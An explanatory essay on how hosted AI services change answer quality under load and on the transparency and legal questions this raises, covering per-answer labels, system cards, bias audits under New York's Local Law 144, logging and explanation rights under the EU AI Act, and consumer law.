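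| Status page | The time of a recognised incident | Which answers it affected |
| Fallback notice on the answer | A substitute model for that answer | Changes to the same model |

### A changelog entry and a label on the answer

Unlike a changelog, which describes changes to the service, a label describes one answer. The difference matters little for a lasting change, such as a new default setting, if the provider announces it on time. But when OpenAI accidentally reduced ChatGPT's Extended thinking in January 2026, users learned of the change only when OpenAI reversed it.

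Even a prompt and honest changelog is not enough when load causes the change. Suppose a provider reports that 4% of yesterday afternoon's answers came from a smaller model. Someone who received ten answers that afternoon can calculate a 34% chance that at least one was affected, but would need a label on each answer to know which.

A label also has to reach the person who needs it. If a recruitment company uses a hosted model to rank job applicants, the model's provider might use a response field to tell the company about a fallback. The company then has to tell the employer, who has to tell the applicant. If any of them doesn't pass the information on, the change is silent for the applicant.

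### System cards and one-off audits

A system card is a developer's description of a model's abilities, risks and test results, usually published when the model is released. Its scores apply to the configuration the developer tested. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) note that pre-release tests mostly take place in controlled environments that cannot account for real-world conditions.

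Suppose a card lists an accuracy of 90%, and the operator degrades 5% of live answers, so that only 80% of those are right. Average live accuracy is then 89.5%, which is close to the card's figure, but the card does not describe the system that gave the degraded answers. A more useful card would include the configuration tested, the score at the lowest quality the operator permits, and the share of live answers below normal quality. The last figure would need regular updates.

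A one-off bias audit has the same weakness. New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. Auditors normally use data from the tool's past use, but can use test data if there is too little past data.

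Suppose a tool shortlists 30% of men at all times, but 27% of women when it is idle and 21% when it is overloaded (invented figures).

| Data behind the ratio | Women's selection rate | Ratio to men's |
|---|---|---|
| Test on an idle system | 27% | 0.90 |
| Past use, with 20% of applications under overload | 25.8% | 0.86 |
| A later month, with 60% under overload | 23.4% | 0.78 |
| Applications under overload only | 21% | 0.70 |

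A common rule of thumb in US employment law treats a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign, although Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. Neither the idle test nor the audit of past use gives a ratio below 0.80. The employer could keep using the tool through the busy month because the audit is less than a year old and neither the tool nor its name has changed. Real data are better than test data here only if load stays similar and the auditor splits the results by resource state.

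### Explaining and repeating a contested decision

An explanation can be wrong about a decision if the operator produces it later, on a system in a different state. Take a lender that approves applicants who score at least 0.50, where

score = 0.30 + 0.03 × years of repayment history − 0.10 × missed payments.

An applicant with 12 years of history and one missed payment should score 0.56 and get the loan. But the database is busy, the lookup times out, and the software records zero years of history instead. The score falls to 0.20, and the lender refuses the loan.

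If the applicant complains and the lender reruns the application a week later, the lookup works and the system approves the loan, so the lender cannot see why the application was first refused. If the lender uses the logged inputs instead, it will explain that the applicant had no repayment history. That explanation matches the calculation, but the applicant did have a repayment history. The lender can find the true reason only if the log recorded the timeout separately from the zero.

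Repeating the decision exactly shows what happened, and requires the kind of per-request record described earlier. An applicant mostly wants the decision made again with complete data, to find out whether they should have got the loan. An auditor who needs to know how many other people the timeout affected wants the exact repeat as well.

Without a full record, the lender can still rerun the case with the system in several states. If the system refuses every time, load probably made no difference. If it refuses only when the lookup fails, load is a plausible cause, but the lender cannot prove it.

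The provider may also have retired the model. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI gave 90 days' notice that it would remove o3 from ChatGPT, and 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5. When it retired the GPT-5.1 models in March, existing conversations automatically continued on newer models. Someone who reopened an old GPT-5.1 conversation to reproduce a disputed answer would have been testing a different model.

### What the EU AI Act requires, and from when

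Most of the AI Act's relevant duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI for listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. An ordinary chatbot is usually not high-risk. Its provider must make clear that users are dealing with an AI, but that rule does not require the provider to disclose which model answered.

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the products, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A hiring tool first sold in 2026 could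 therefore remain exempt for years.

*Article 13* of the amended EU AI Act, which the European Commission publishes online, requires the provider's instructions to state the accuracy users can expect and any "known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect it. The instructions must also cover the computing resources the system needs and, when appropriate, its performance for specific groups. The article does not mention load, but it can reasonably be read as requiring a provider who knows that accuracy falls under load to disclose this, along with any wider gap in performance between groups.

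The accuracy duty is harder to apply. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to perform "consistently" throughout their lifecycle. This could refer to decline over the years or to temporary drops when demand peaks each day. The article also allows backup plans for robustness, and a smaller fallback model is arguably such a plan. Switching to one could therefore help a provider meet the robustness requirement but make it harder to meet the consistency requirement. Mishcon's *Recital 74*, which reproduces an explanatory passage of the law, urges providers to describe performance without misleading statements, but recitals do not create duties of their own.

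Logging rules also leave room for these changes to go unrecorded. Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to record events that help identify risks or substantial modifications and help monitor its operation. The article lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as the start and end of each use, and none describes the state of the servers. According to *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, current logs typically hold inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors. Such a log would probably show a fallback or a failed search, but could miss a lower reasoning limit or an evicted part of the KV cache. The paper's own objection is that these logs leave out how people and AI share the work.

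Companies that use high-risk systems, which the Act calls deployers, have to monitor them and keep any logs they control for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. Banks keep these logs with the records that EU financial services law requires. But an employer that rejects a job applicant in January could delete its log in July and receive a complaint in August. The employer's log may also lack important details, such as batch sizes and precision settings, because the company that hosts the model holds them.

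The 2026 amendments help a little with this. The provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model inside it must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The amendments name AI models explicitly and add fines for breaches. A provider could use such an agreement to obtain load records, but the Act does not list them among the things a supplier must share.

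*Article 72* requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after sale, throughout the systems' lifetime. A monthly average might satisfy a loose reading of this duty while hiding drops in performance during busy hours. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a template for monitoring plans, and could use it to request results at different loads.

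### When is a fallback a substantial modification?

A substantial modification can require a new assessment of whether the system complies with the Act. The definition included in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* covers a change after the system goes on the market that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment, if the change affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

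A fallback that the provider planned, tested and included in that assessment would therefore not count as a modification, though the instructions must still describe it. An operator that improvises during an outage by sending credit applications to an untested model has a weaker case. It could argue that a twenty-minute switch is a fault and not a modification, but the definition sets no minimum duration. Either way, the rule gives providers a good reason to test their fallbacks in advance.

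### The right to an explanation

Mishcon's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making* reproduces the rule most useful to the refused applicant. People who suffer a significant adverse decision based on a listed high-risk system can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. If the system replaced 12 years of repayment history with a zero, the replacement is surely a main element. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. An account of how the system normally works would not enable the applicant to do that.

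artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026 as the date on which this right took effect. But the rules that define which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so whether anyone can use the right before then is a matter of interpretation.

European data protection law gives people a right to an explanation when a company makes certain significant decisions about them entirely by automated means. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian case in which a mobile phone company had refused someone a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the person was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied. The case did not concern load, but the word "actually" would help an applicant whose data arrived late, because the explanation has to cover how the system handled their own case.

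### Consumer law and US guidance

Consumer law can also apply to ordinary chatbots. In the EU, companies may not mislead consumers about the main characteristics of a service, and a digital service has to match its contract and the quality consumers can reasonably expect. In the US, the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims that matter to consumers' choices. Businesses that buy API access depend more on their contracts.

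The clearest case would be a provider that sells one model and secretly answers from a smaller one. Running the same model at lower precision is a less clear case, since a model's name does not usually specify its numerical precision. Rounding differences between batches would be a weak basis for a complaint unless the provider had promised repeatable answers. A company that publicly promises not to lower quality because of demand takes on more legal risk, because customers and regulators can test that specific claim. No court appears to have decided how these rules apply to a model that changes with load.

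US federal guidance on monitoring is at an early stage. Rao and colleagues' report, which draws on three workshops in 2025 and 87 papers, lists problems but does not set rules. Workshop participants described a lack of trusted standards for monitoring methods and even uncertainty about what to measure.

Rao and colleagues separate functionality monitoring, which checks whether a system still works as intended, from operational monitoring, which checks whether its infrastructure provides consistent service. Both can miss the effects of load. If a server lowers its precision to stay fast, the team that watches response times sees no problem, and the team that tests answers may not know how busy the server was. Operational monitoring was one of the less discussed categories in both the workshops and the papers.

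### Should every affected answer carry a label?

The main argument for labels is that only the operator knows when an answer was degraded, while the user bears the consequences. A user who knows that a document search failed can check the answer or ask again later. Labels would also let outsiders count degraded answers by hour, language or subscription plan without the statistical tests described earlier.

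Providers can object that labels reveal commercial secrets. A competitor could send one request a minute for four hours and use the 240 labels to estimate when the provider runs short of capacity. But response times and rate-limit errors already reveal some of this, and a label such as "smaller model" contains no figures on cost or hardware. Providers can give more detailed records to a regulator in confidence. The court in the Austrian case took a similar approach to trade secrets. A company has to show them to the authority or court, which weighs them against the person's right to an explanation.

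A better objection is that labels can weaken security. An attacker who sees "safety filter not run" learns that their attempt to overload the filter has worked. Sending the label only to the developer, as Azure does, reduces this risk but does not remove it, since an attacker can also be a developer. For dangerous requests, withholding the answer is safer than labelling it. Detailed labels can also harm privacy. Rao and colleagues cite a warning from research on AI agents that timestamps and activity records could help outsiders identify users.

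Providers could also get around the rule by selling access to "auto" instead of a named model, because every substitute would then count as the advertised product and need no label. A stricter rule would require a label whenever an answer came from a configuration without test results published by the company. To avoid labels, the company would have to test its degraded modes and publish the scores.

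The last objection is that people ignore notices. They click away cookie banners, and some Claude Code users evidently missed the pop-up about its lower default effort. Labelling every answer whose batch size differed from the previous answer's would be useless, because almost every answer would carry the label. Labels for people should be rare and suggest an action, as in "The document search failed. Try again in ten minutes."

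Software can act on a label even when no person reads it. Suppose a lender makes 1,000 automated decisions a day and 30 of them carry a "data missing" flag. Its software can hold any refusals among those 30 and rerun them when the database recovers, before the applicants hear anything. The case for labels is therefore strongest in automated decisions, where the person affected may never see the model's answer.
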